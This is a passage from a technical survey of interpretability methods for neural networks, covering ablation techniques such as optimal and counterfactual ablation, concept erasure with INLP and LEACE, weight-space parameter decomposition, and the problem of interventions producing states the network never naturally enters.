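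In their example, a classifier has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. It gives the first label a probability of 1 on one input and 0 on the other. If the component's information disappeared and the model handled this sensibly, it would give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model gives the correct label a probability of 0 and the loss is infinite. Both interventions remove the same information, so the difference in loss comes from spoofing.

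Spoofing is a separate problem from the unnatural states that an ablation can create. Li and Janson note that the value of one neuron can usually be worked out almost exactly from the others in its layer, so nearly any change to it produces a combination of values that no input would. Some of these changes are harmless because later layers respond to the old and new values in the same way. Inserting a complete, natural state from another input can still cause severe spoofing.

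### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson try to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible by asking how well the model could have performed on a task without the component. They require total ablation, meaning that the replacement value is independent of the input. Zero, mean and resample ablation meet this requirement, but Gaussian noise and counterfactual ablation do not, because their replacement values depend on the original input and may contain information about it.

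Let *M*(*x*) be the model's normal output and *M*(*x*, *a*) its output when the component has the value *a*. For a loss *L* that is zero when two outputs agree, the average loss from inserting *a* on every input is

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[L(M(X, a), M(X))\big].$$

Optimal ablation inserts the constant *a*\* that makes *g* as small as possible. No other total ablation can have a smaller loss gap. To see why, let *A* be the replacement value that some other method uses, which may be random. Because *A* is independent of the input, its loss gap is the average of *g* over the values that *A* takes, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum:

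$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_A[g(A)] \ge g(a^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}.$$

The proof fails for counterfactual ablation, which can use a different value for each input and so might do less damage than any constant.

In the number example, the optimal value is 5.73, while the mean is 6. With 5.73, the model gives "are" a probability of 55 percent, which is the average of its normal probabilities for the two kinds of sentence. The mean would be the best constant if the later computation were linear and the loss were the squared error, but a transformer's later layers are usually far from linear. In a real network, Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent, which finds a good value but not necessarily the best one.

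They tested the method in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the earlier task of predicting "John" as the person Mary hands something to. They ablated each attention head and multilayer perceptron one at a time. For counterfactual ablation, they replaced the names in each prompt with other names chosen at random.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual mean | Optimal | Counterfactual |
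|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss gap | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0412 | 0.0035 | 0.0296 |
| Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 31.7% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 0.907 | 1 |

The theorem guarantees that the optimal gap is smaller than the gaps for zero, mean and resample ablation, but it doesn't guarantee a difference as large as the one measured. For the median component, a better constant would have avoided about two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation and nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation. Li and Janson attribute all of this avoidable damage to spoofing.

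They also cite the high correlation with counterfactual ablation as support for their method, since they consider counterfactual ablation the best earlier way to isolate deletion. The two methods rank components similarly, but the gaps they measure can differ in size. For the median component, the optimal gap was 89 percent of the counterfactual gap, yet the average optimal gap was about an eighth of the average counterfactual gap. A few components must have much larger gaps under counterfactual ablation, perhaps because they carry the names and the counterfactual prompt supplies wrong ones.

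Li and Janson also searched for circuits, small sets of connections that can perform the task when everything else is ablated. With 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections intact, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32 percent lower than the best under counterfactual ablation and 88 percent lower than the best under resampling.

A test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL compared Gaussian noise with a trained constant as ways to hide the subject of a sentence. The probability of the right answer fell from 30.6 percent to 12.3 percent with noise and to 8.7 percent with the constant. The constant was trained to preserve the right answer as far as possible, so the higher probability with noise suggests that the noise left some information about the subject in place.

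### Comparisons in other models

In many newer models, zero and mean ablation give almost the same result. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared them in seven language models by ablating the 1 percent of units most involved in a grammatical task. Across tasks, the accuracy losses from the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.988 in five models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, but only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations in the five models were close to zero, so both methods inserted nearly the same value. Their agreement therefore does not show that this value is neutral. The methods differ most in GPT-2, the model family Li and Janson tested, so the large gap they found between zero and optimal ablation may not carry over to models whose average activations are close to zero.

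*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that zero ablation and mean ablation gave similar results. It ablated the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for mathematical word problems. Performance on those problems fell by 40.6 percent with zero ablation and 36.3 percent with mean ablation, a difference within the variation between samples.

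The online post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1* reports that zeroing one attention head reduced the activity of a sparse autoencoder feature by 57 percent, but replacing the head's output with its mean increased that activity by 7 percent. Ablating another head reduced a different feature's activity by about 30 percent under both methods. The second result is much better evidence that the feature depends on the head, because it does not come from one unusual replacement value.

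Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed peak ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its most common value. They ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, which normally predicts the next token correctly 60.1 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 51.3 percent with peak ablation, 49.7 percent with the mean and 48.0 percent with zero. Resampling lowered it to between 17.9 and 27.0 percent. However, the replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, which is a harsher test than resampling from similar prompts. In an image model, peak, mean and zero ablation gave statistically indistinguishable results.

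The choice of ablation also affects which method for finding important components looks best. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used a fast approximation to activation patching to find circuits in models with up to 8 billion parameters. They then replaced everything outside each circuit with counterfactual activations and scored how closely the circuit matched the full model, with 0 as a perfect score. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, circuits chosen with counterfactual ablation scored 0.03, compared with 0.29 for mean ablation and 0.30 for optimal ablation. In Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), the scores were 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16 respectively.

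The researchers expected counterfactual ablation to score best because they also used it to evaluate the circuits, so these scores do not show that it is better in general. They could not run optimal ablation on the larger models because it took too long. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) changed the evaluation instead, and found that some gradient-based methods that did well when evaluated with interchange interventions did much worse with zero ablation.

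### When best achievable performance is the wrong measure

A large optimal gap is strong evidence that the model needs information from a component, because even the best constant replacement cannot make up for its loss. A small gap is harder to interpret. Redwood Research describes a model that normally uses two modules, M1 and M2, but can switch to a third, M3, if M2 outputs zero. It learned to do this from dropout, a training method that randomly switches parts off. Setting M2 to zero does almost no damage, so its optimal gap is close to zero. But resampling M2 does a lot of damage, because the model uses the wrong value instead of switching to M3.

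Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. The model can work without M2, but it does use M2 when M2 is working. Someone deciding whether to delete M2 to save memory needs to know the first fact, while someone explaining how the model reached its output needs to know the second. Optimal ablation is a poor choice for explaining how the model reached its output.

Li and Janson acknowledge that their constants may activate mechanisms the model did not use for the task before. They think this is unlikely to happen often, since keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. But on the task they studied, GPT-2 small does adjust when parts are removed, as seen in L10H7 and its companion head.

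A researcher may also want to know whether a component can change a decision, rather than whether the decision depends on it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that these two questions can have different answers even in a simple additive model. Suppose the model answers "yes" if its total score is positive. On the current input the score is −1, and each of several components contributes −0.5 to it. On another input, each contributes 1. Replacing any one component's contribution with its value from the other input raises the score by 1.5, to 0.5, and changes the answer to "yes", so each component can change the decision. Removing any one component raises the score by only 0.5, to −0.5, so the answer stays "no" and doesn't depend on that component.

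Optimal ablation can miss an effect entirely if the component does the same thing on every test input. For example, if a single attention head produced the general bias towards "are", its mean output would also add 1 to the logit difference, and so would the optimal constant. Mean ablation and optimal ablation would both show no effect, whereas zeroing the head's output would remove the bias.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies attention heads in models trained to reason, splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on a given input. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, while zero ablation removes both. The study used zero ablation, partly because mean ablation had barely distinguished between groups of heads in early trials. In its analysis, a large effect counts only as evidence that the model needs the head's complete output. Zero ablation is the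 relevant test for a functional constraint that pushes equally hard against certain outputs on every input, although some of the damage may come from spoofing.

Training a model with dropout would teach later layers to treat zero as a sign that a component is off. But Li and Janson point out that this produces a different model, with more duplicated work, because training would favor computations that still work when parts are missing. Studying that model would not show how the original one works.

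## Removing information or mechanisms that are spread out

When a property such as grammatical number is spread over many neurons that also carry other information, replacing those neurons' activations also removes the other information. Concept erasure edits the activation vector so that a probe can no longer predict a chosen property from it. Parameter decomposition does something similar for mechanisms by splitting a network's weights into parts that a researcher can remove separately.

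### Iterative nullspace projection

An influential early eraser, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), comes from *Null It Out* (2020). It trains a linear probe to predict the property, then removes whatever the probe relied on. For a property with two values, the probe relies on a single direction *w*. If *w* has length 1, the edited vector is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - w(w^{\top}h).$$

Removing the probe's direction from the vectors makes the probe give the same answer on every input. But a new probe can often still predict the property, because several directions may each carry part of the information. INLP therefore trains another probe on the edited vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until new probes do no better than always guessing the most common value.

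In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which linguistic properties BERT relies on to predict words. They hid a word, erased one property from BERT's final vector at that position, and checked whether BERT still predicted the word. For comparison, they removed as many random directions as INLP had removed.

| Property erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure (commonest label) | Word accuracy before | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property erased |
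|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 820 | 71% (11%) | 57.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 675 | 78% (13%) | 57.0% | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 240 | 84% (32%) | 57.0% | 54.6% | 33.3% |
| Type of named entity | 95 | 91% (86%) | 57.7% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Start of a phrase | 35 | 86% (59%) | 57.7% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| End of a phrase | 52 | 83% (59%) | 57.7% | 57.3% | 56.2% |

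A probe could read both the 12 parts of speech and the phrase boundaries from the vector, but erasing part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 24 points, while erasing a phrase boundary lowered it by less than 2. Without part-of-speech information, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words like "rotate", "say" and "final". Its accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78 to 4 percent, while on nouns it fell only from 43 to 34 percent.

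INLP can remove much more than the information it targets. In the first row, it removed 820 directions from BERT's vectors, which have only 768 dimensions. This left nothing, so the result isn't evidence about grammatical relations in particular.

### LEACE

INLP removes so much because it has no rule for finding the smallest sufficient edit. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived one. They proved that three statements about a vector *X* and a set of labels *Z* are equivalent:

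- No linear predictor of the label does better than one that ignores *X* and always gives the same answer.
- The average of *X* is the same for every label.
- Every entry of *X* has zero covariance with every label.

The second statement implies the first because a linear predictor's average output for a label depends only on the average vector for that label. If those averages are all equal, the predictor gains nothing from using *X*. This holds for any convex loss, including the standard loss for training classifiers.

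To erase a concept, it is therefore enough to make the averages equal. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that, for gender in word vectors, one projection based on the averages worked about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other relationships between words less. LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible edit, measured by mean squared distance:

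$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

The matrix *W* rescales the centered vector so that it has the same variance in every direction. *P* keeps only the part of the rescaled vector that covaries with the labels, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from the original vector.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, but left the words visible and erased part of speech from one layer at a time. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, whereas 20 rounds of INLP removed 360. Erasure did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. Since INLP removed almost half the vector, the LEACE result is the better guide to where part of speech matters.

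### What survives erasure

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear predictors, but a network's later layers are not linear. In the equality network, the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ already meet LEACE's condition for the property "the first pair matches", because the matching pairs, (0, 0) and (1, 1), have the same average as the others, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both average (0.5, 0.5). LEACE would therefore leave the inputs unchanged, yet the next layer computes the property as |*x*₁ − *x*₂|.

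Linear information can also survive within subsets of the data. Suppose a neuron's activation is higher for plural subjects in questions and lower for plural subjects in statements. Its average over all sentences could be the same for singular and plural subjects, even though a linear probe trained only on questions would distinguish them. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) tested for this by training separate probes within each class of the main task. On a set of short biographies, most erasers met the overall linear criterion but left a lot of information about the concept within the classes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even the overall guarantee applies only to the data used to fit the eraser and does not automatically extend to new data.

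Some erasers target non-linear information too. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove it gradually and track how much useful information is lost. Less was lost in more capable models, whose representations kept different properties more separate. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that earlier non-linear methods offered limited guarantees. It derives a guarantee for representations that are independent of the concept but still allow the original vector to be reconstructed once the concept is supplied. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general method can block every non-linear way of reading the concept without damaging the vector, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, the information could be encrypted.

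Later layers can also restore a property after an erasure. Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer of BERT and trained new probes on the layers after it. With the words visible, erasing it from any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points for the layers after those. If an early erasure has little effect, the network may therefore still use the information, having recovered it in later layers.

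To prevent the network from recovering erased information, Belrose and colleagues erased information about part of speech at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They started at the first layer and fitted each eraser to activations that the earlier erasures had already changed. In LLaMA 7B, a language model from 2023, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random subspaces of the same size had no measurable effect. An older linear eraser that ignores correlations between features raised the loss to 3.24, which would have made part of speech look far more important.

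Even LEACE may do more than remove information. After scrubbing, the language model Pythia 12B had a loss of 3.20. A predictor that uses only token frequencies would have a lower loss, 2.66, even though it also uses no part-of-speech information from the context. At least some of the damage must therefore come from giving later layers misleading input, which Li and Janson call spoofing.

### Erasing one of two correlated concepts

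Suppose a model stores a noun's number in one neuron, *h*₁, which is 1 for plural and −1 for singular. A second neuron, *h*₂, stores whether the noun refers to a living thing, with 1 for animate and −1 for inanimate. The model uses only the second neuron to choose between "who" and "which":

$$\text{logit}(\textit{who}) - \text{logit}(\textit{which}) = 2h_2 - 1.$$

In the sentences used to fit the eraser, half the nouns are plural and half are animate, but most plural nouns are animate and most singular nouns are not. The two neurons have the same value in 80 percent of sentences, which gives a correlation of 0.6. The covariance with number is 1 for *h*₁ and 0.6 for *h*₂, so erasing number with LEACE gives

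$$(h_1, h_2) \rightarrow (0,\; h_2 - 0.6h_1).$$

| Noun | Share of sentences | Vector before | Vector after | Logit difference before | Logit difference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, animate | 40% | (1, 1) | (0, 0.4) | 1 | **−0.2** |
| Plural, inanimate | 10% | (1, −1) | (0, −1.6) | −3 | −4.2 |
| Singular, animate | 10% | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.6) | 1 | 2.2 |
| Singular, inanimate | 40% | (−1, −1) | (0, −0.4) | −3 | −1.8 |

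The model now chooses "which" for plural animate nouns, such as "nurses". Erasing number changed the output in 40 percent of sentences, although the model never used number to choose the pronoun. The change comes entirely from the edit to the animacy neuron, which reduced that neuron's variance by 36 percent.

A non-linear classifier can also still recover grammatical number after the erasure. The second neuron is now 0.4 or −1.6 for plural nouns and 1.6 or −0.4 for singular ones, so its value alone identifies number exactly. Before the edit, this neuron alone could predict number with only 80 percent accuracy.

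A researcher could instead fit the eraser to sentences in which number and animacy are independent. LEACE would then set *h*₁ to zero and leave *h*₂ alone, and the choice of pronoun would not change. But on the original sentences, a linear probe could still predict number from animacy with 80 percent accuracy. When two concepts are correlated, removing everything that predicts the first also removes some information about the second.

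### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both sides of this trade-off. Completeness is how fully an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties. Reliability is their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low:

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}.$$

Researchers tested six interventions on BERT using sentences such as "The boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. The interventions were meant to remove or swap the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", without changing that of "keys". To score them, the researchers trained separate validation probes on data in which the two nouns' numbers were independent. After a complete removal, the probe for the subject's number should assign 50 percent each to singular and plural. After a complete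 swap from singular to plural, it should assign 100 percent to plural. In both cases, the probe for the number of "keys" should give the same probabilities as before the intervention.

Each method has a setting for the strength of the intervention. These are the final-layer scores at the setting with the highest reliability:

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
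| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Linear swap | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Non-linear swap | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Non-linear swap | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Non-linear swap | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, but pushes the vector to the other side of each probe's boundary instead of projecting it onto the boundary. The non-linear methods adjust the vector, within a set limit, until a non-linear probe predicts the other grammatical number. Strengthening an intervention eventually made it less selective. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes the same risk for more powerful interventions in general.

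No method did well at every layer. The non-linear swaps were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. BERT normally chose the right verb form 98.6 percent of the time, but at most settings, AlterRep in the final layer made it choose the wrong one almost every time.

The low completeness of the removal methods is harder to interpret. A score of 0.33 means that the validation probe still gave either singular or plural a probability of about 83 percent on average, but the score does not depend on whether that answer was correct. If the probe answered "plural" with high confidence for every edited vector, completeness would be low even though no information about number remained. Canby and colleagues suggest that this might happen because English has no nouns without a number, so their probes never saw a vector like the ones that removal aims to produce. Their results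 are therefore better evidence for using swaps than for the claim that INLP leaves most of the information in place. They did not test LEACE, and they measured selectivity on only one other property.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. Its own swap method had perfect completeness and, with one exception, the highest reliability of the four methods compared. All four were swap methods, so the comparison does not show whether removal works better in newer models.

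### Splitting weights into mechanisms

Concept erasure removes information from activations but doesn't change the computations that produce and use that information. To remove a mechanism such as a functional constraint, a researcher has to separate it from other mechanisms that use the same weights.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition, which treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and splits it into components. The components add up to the original weights, only a few are needed for any one input, and each is as simple as possible. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate every component's influence on the output. It then runs the network with only the *k* most influential components and trains them to reproduce the original output.

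The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with small errors. But every component was as large as the whole network, the estimates of influence could be poor, and a slightly wrong choice of *k* could spoil the result.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the estimates with actual ablations. They split each weight matrix into simple pieces,

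$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top},$$

where each piece reads the incoming vector along one direction, *v*, and writes its result along another, *u*. The procedure is:

1. For each input *x*, small auxiliary networks predict the importance *g* of each piece, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed).
2. Multiply each piece by a random number between its *g* and 1. A piece with *g* = 1 stays intact, while one with *g* = 0 may lose any fraction of its strength.
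3. Run the network with these altered weights and compare its output with the original output.
4. Train the pieces and the auxiliary networks to keep the outputs the same, the importances low, and the sum of the pieces equal to the original weights.

A piece is unimportant on an input if removing any amount of it, in any combination with other unimportant pieces, leaves the output unchanged. This differs from removing one piece alone. If two pieces do the same job and either is enough, removing one has no effect, but they can't both count as unimportant, because removing both would change the output. The training would tend to mark one as important and the other as removable, even if the original network used both. Two pieces that cancel each other both count as important, because removing only one would change the output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey therefore distinguish importance in this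 sense from Lewis's causal dependence.

One toy network compresses five features into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Its weight matrix has one column for each feature, so the correct decomposition has five pieces. The method could use up to 20 pieces. Five pointed in the same directions as the columns, and the other 15 were negligible. The earlier method had also found the right directions but made the weights about 10 percent too small.

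Another toy network computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons. The new method split the neurons' incoming weights into 100 pieces, one per function, but treated their outgoing weights as a single mechanism. The earlier method had split the outgoing weights into 100 pieces as well. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think the single mechanism is correct, but they weren't sure beforehand what to expect, so this part of the result is weaker evidence than the five-feature test, where the answer was known in advance. The method also worked on networks with two and three layers, although the results varied with the random starting point.

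### Decomposing language models

Random ablations are unlikely to find the few combinations that would do the most damage. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) added an adversarial search for these combinations during training. It split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 pieces, excluding the matrices that convert tokens to and from vectors. About 10,000 of these pieces were ever important, and an average of 205 were important at each position in a text.

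The pieces with an importance above zero reproduced much of the model's behavior, but not all of it. When only those pieces remained, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12 percent of its training.

The adversarial search also found many failures. After 20 steps, removing supposedly unimportant pieces changed the model's predictions by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.83. The divergence rose to 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. For this model, an "unimportant" piece is therefore usually safe to remove, but some combinations of these pieces are not.

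Without the requirement about combinations, a decomposition could pass by having a separate piece for each training input, with each piece producing the right output when all the others are removed. These pieces would amount to a table of answers and reveal nothing about how the network computes them. The requirement rules this out because the output must also stay the same when other pieces are left in. But Bushnaq and colleagues argue that an unlimited search would be too strict, because it could combine tiny effects from many unused pieces into a large one. They do not know how much robustness is enough.

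Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduced the computation by decomposing only the mechanisms used on chosen inputs. Everything else goes into one large remainder, which stays on for ordinary text during training. In a 12-layer model, they targeted two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". They found 248 pieces, some specific to one completion. Removing the pieces specific to a completion eliminated it and barely changed predictions on other text. When they decomposed the model using only the two target lines, removing any of the resulting pieces badly disrupted predictions on other text.

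They then exchanged the output directions of two pairs of pieces. The model now completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in ordinary code. The swaps are stronger evidence than the removals, because training had not optimized for them to work. They tried only those two pairs, and both swaps worked.

These completions are short, memorized and easy to isolate. When Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted all code in CSS, a language for styling web pages, they found 1,638 pieces. The model also used many of these for other text, so removing all 1,638 would have damaged much more than CSS. The method can also miss a mechanism that has a backup, because the pieces it keeps may reproduce the output without that mechanism.

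The largest models in the demonstrations so far have about 100 million parameters. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), this is one to three orders of magnitude smaller than the Gemma 2 language models, which already have large public sets of sparse autoencoder features.

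## Checking that the altered state is one the network could be in

An intervention can put a network into a state that it never enters on ordinary inputs. The states it does enter on those inputs make up its natural distribution, and an altered state's distance from them is its divergence. The later layers were trained only on natural states, so their response to a divergent state may reveal little about how the network normally works. The philosophical accounts behind these experiments do not rule out such states.

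### Surgical changes and backtracking

In Woodward's account, an intervention that tests whether X causes Y has to meet four conditions:

- It changes the value of X.
- It overrides the other causes of X.
- It affects Y only by way of X.
- It is not correlated with other causes of Y that act independently of X.

Suppose a drug lowers cholesterol but also thins the blood. If patients who take it have fewer strokes, this does not show that cholesterol causes strokes. Philosophers call such an intervention "fat-handed", because it changes more than its target.

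Overwriting a vector of activations meets all four conditions if X is the vector, since the change reaches the rest of the network only through that vector. The overwrite can still be fat-handed if X is a property the vector encodes. For example, replacing the whole vector at "keys" with one from a sentence about a dog changes the noun's meaning as well as its grammatical number, which is one reason to swap only the direction that encodes number. Changing the number state always changes some activations too, but Woodward does not count this as fat-handed, because a higher-level property cannot change unless the lower-level properties it depends on also change.

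The four conditions concern how a change is made and don't limit the new value, so setting a neuron to a thousand times its largest natural value is as surgical as setting it to zero.

Lewis's small miracle, which keeps the past fixed and briefly breaks a law at one place, also doesn't ensure that the altered state is one the network could be in. In the equality network, no input sets both *h*₁ and *h*₂ to 1, so forcing them to 1 together requires such a miracle.

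Backtracking, which Lewis ruled out, would avoid impossible states by changing the past so that the altered state arises naturally. But it would also make a storm seem to depend on the barometer reading, because changing the reading would mean changing the air pressure that causes both.

*The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) proposes a method for small networks that amounts to backtracking. Its "coherent counterfactual ablations" silence a group of neurons by changing the network's input. The method moves the input gradually, choosing the smallest movement that lowers the activations of all the group's active neurons at the same rate, and stops when they reach zero. The network computes every other activation from the new input, so each state along the way results from some input, though that input may be unlike any in the data.

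Suppose we silence *h*₁ in this way when the equality network's input is (1, 0, 0, 0). The input moves to (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), where the first pair matches, and the answer changes from "different" to "same". Now suppose we add a spare neuron that also computes ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) but has no outgoing connections. Like the barometer, it has no effect on the outcome, so overwriting it with zero doesn't change the answer. But silencing it by Bleher's method does, because the method moves the input to the same place as before.

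Pearl's three-step procedure for computing a counterfactual keeps the background variables at their inferred values. Bleher describes his method as carrying out these steps, but it changes the network's input, which is the background variable. He built a network by hand to identify which quarter of a plane a point lies in. Because the method changes the input, the links that appeared after the least suppression ran in both directions between early and late neurons, even though a late neuron cannot affect an early one in a forward pass.

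Bleher interprets such links as evidence that neurons encode the same feature, which they can do without one causing the other. But randomly initialized networks produced structures about as large as trained networks did, so the number of links doesn't indicate learning. To find out whether a network uses a state, a researcher still has to overwrite it and then check whether the new state is one the network could be in.

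### An expected answer from an unnatural state

Consider the equality network on the input (1, 0, 1, 0). Neither pair matches, so the answer is "same". If a researcher sets *h*₁ to some value *a* of at least 1, the output becomes

$$y = \text{ReLU}\big((a - 1) - 0.99(a + 1)\big) = \text{ReLU}(0.01a - 1.99).$$

The answer changes to "different" once *a* passes 199, although *h*₁ never exceeds 1 on inputs of 0 and 1. Setting *h*₁ to 0, a natural value, also changes the answer to "different":

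| | *k*₁ | *k*₂ | *k*₃ | *k*₄ | *y* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run (*h*₁ = 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | same |
| *h*₁ set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | different |
| *h*₁ set to 200 | 199 | 0 | 200 | 1 | 0.01 | different |

The two interventions give exactly the same output, one through *k*₂ and the other through *k*₁. When *h*₂ is 0, every positive value of *h*₁ means that the first pair does not match. Someone who believed that a high value of *h*₁ represents a match would wrongly take the last run as confirmation.

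### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Interventions on language models often produce divergent states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* examined three methods. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the researchers added the average difference between two conditions to an activation vector, and separately replaced vectors with their reconstructions by a sparse autoencoder. In Alpaca, they swapped subspaces found by distributed alignment search (DAS). They compared the altered vectors with natural ones using earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. With all three methods, the altered vectors were farther from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other.

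Some divergence is almost unavoidable. The same study proves that swapping individual coordinates between natural states can produce an unnatural state unless every combination of the coordinates' natural values also occurs. The pair (*h*₁, *h*₂) doesn't meet this condition because (1, 1) never occurs, and days arranged in a circle don't meet it either.

A divergent state may still be harmless. The slides for *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* give an example in which the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix:

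$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding any multiple of (1, 1) to the activations doesn't change the layer's output. Such directions make up the matrix's null space. Divergence can also be harmless if the next layer's output depends only on whether a value is positive or negative, and the value has the correct sign after the intervention.

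A departure from the network's natural states is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive in natural states but affects the output after the intervention. Whether this is a problem depends partly on the claim being tested. An intervention that works through a hidden pathway can show that a pathway produces some behavior, but not that the network normally uses that pathway.

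The paper's worked example is a small circuit that takes four activations, *z*₁ to *z*₄, and assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units is positive:

$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \text{ReLU}(0.75z_1 + 0.25z_2 + 0.5z_4 - 0.5), \\ u_2 &= \text{ReLU}(z_2 - 0.5), \\ u_3 &= \text{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - z_3 - z_4). \end{aligned}$$

Each class has two natural states. To turn B into A, the researchers added the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B state.

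| State | (*z*₁, *z*₂, *z*₃, *z*₄) | (*u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Second A state | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| First B state | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Second B state | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First B state, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, **0.5**) | 0.5 |
| Second B state, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

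The intervention succeeds both times, but the first success depends entirely on *u*₃, which is silent on all four natural states.

The researchers then moved the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. The effect disappeared, which they took as confirmation that divergence had produced it. But a mixture of natural states is not always a natural state, just as the center of the circle does not represent a day of the week. The nearest mixture here is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), halfway between the two A states, and the circuit gives it a sum of 0. The same correction would also undo the second success, which did not involve *u*₃, so this check is weaker than it looks.

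A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the circuit, the circuit assigns the first altered state to class A when a context variable is low, but to a third class, C, once that variable passes 0.75. It would assign natural states to C only if the variable passed 1.25. A researcher who tested only low values would miss this side effect, so the paper recommends testing an intervention in several contexts.

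The researchers added a penalty to DAS training to reduce divergence. For each swap, they averaged natural vectors that had the values the altered vector was supposed to represent, and penalized the altered vector's distance from that average. In Alpaca, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In an artificial ten-class task, training on the penalty alone reduced divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 percent. Alignments with less divergence also transferred better to classes not used in the search.

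The penalty applies to harmless and pernicious divergence alike. Its target is also an average, so if the averaged vectors differ widely in other respects, the penalty could pull a vector towards a state that the network never enters.

### Dormant pathways and the dispute over them

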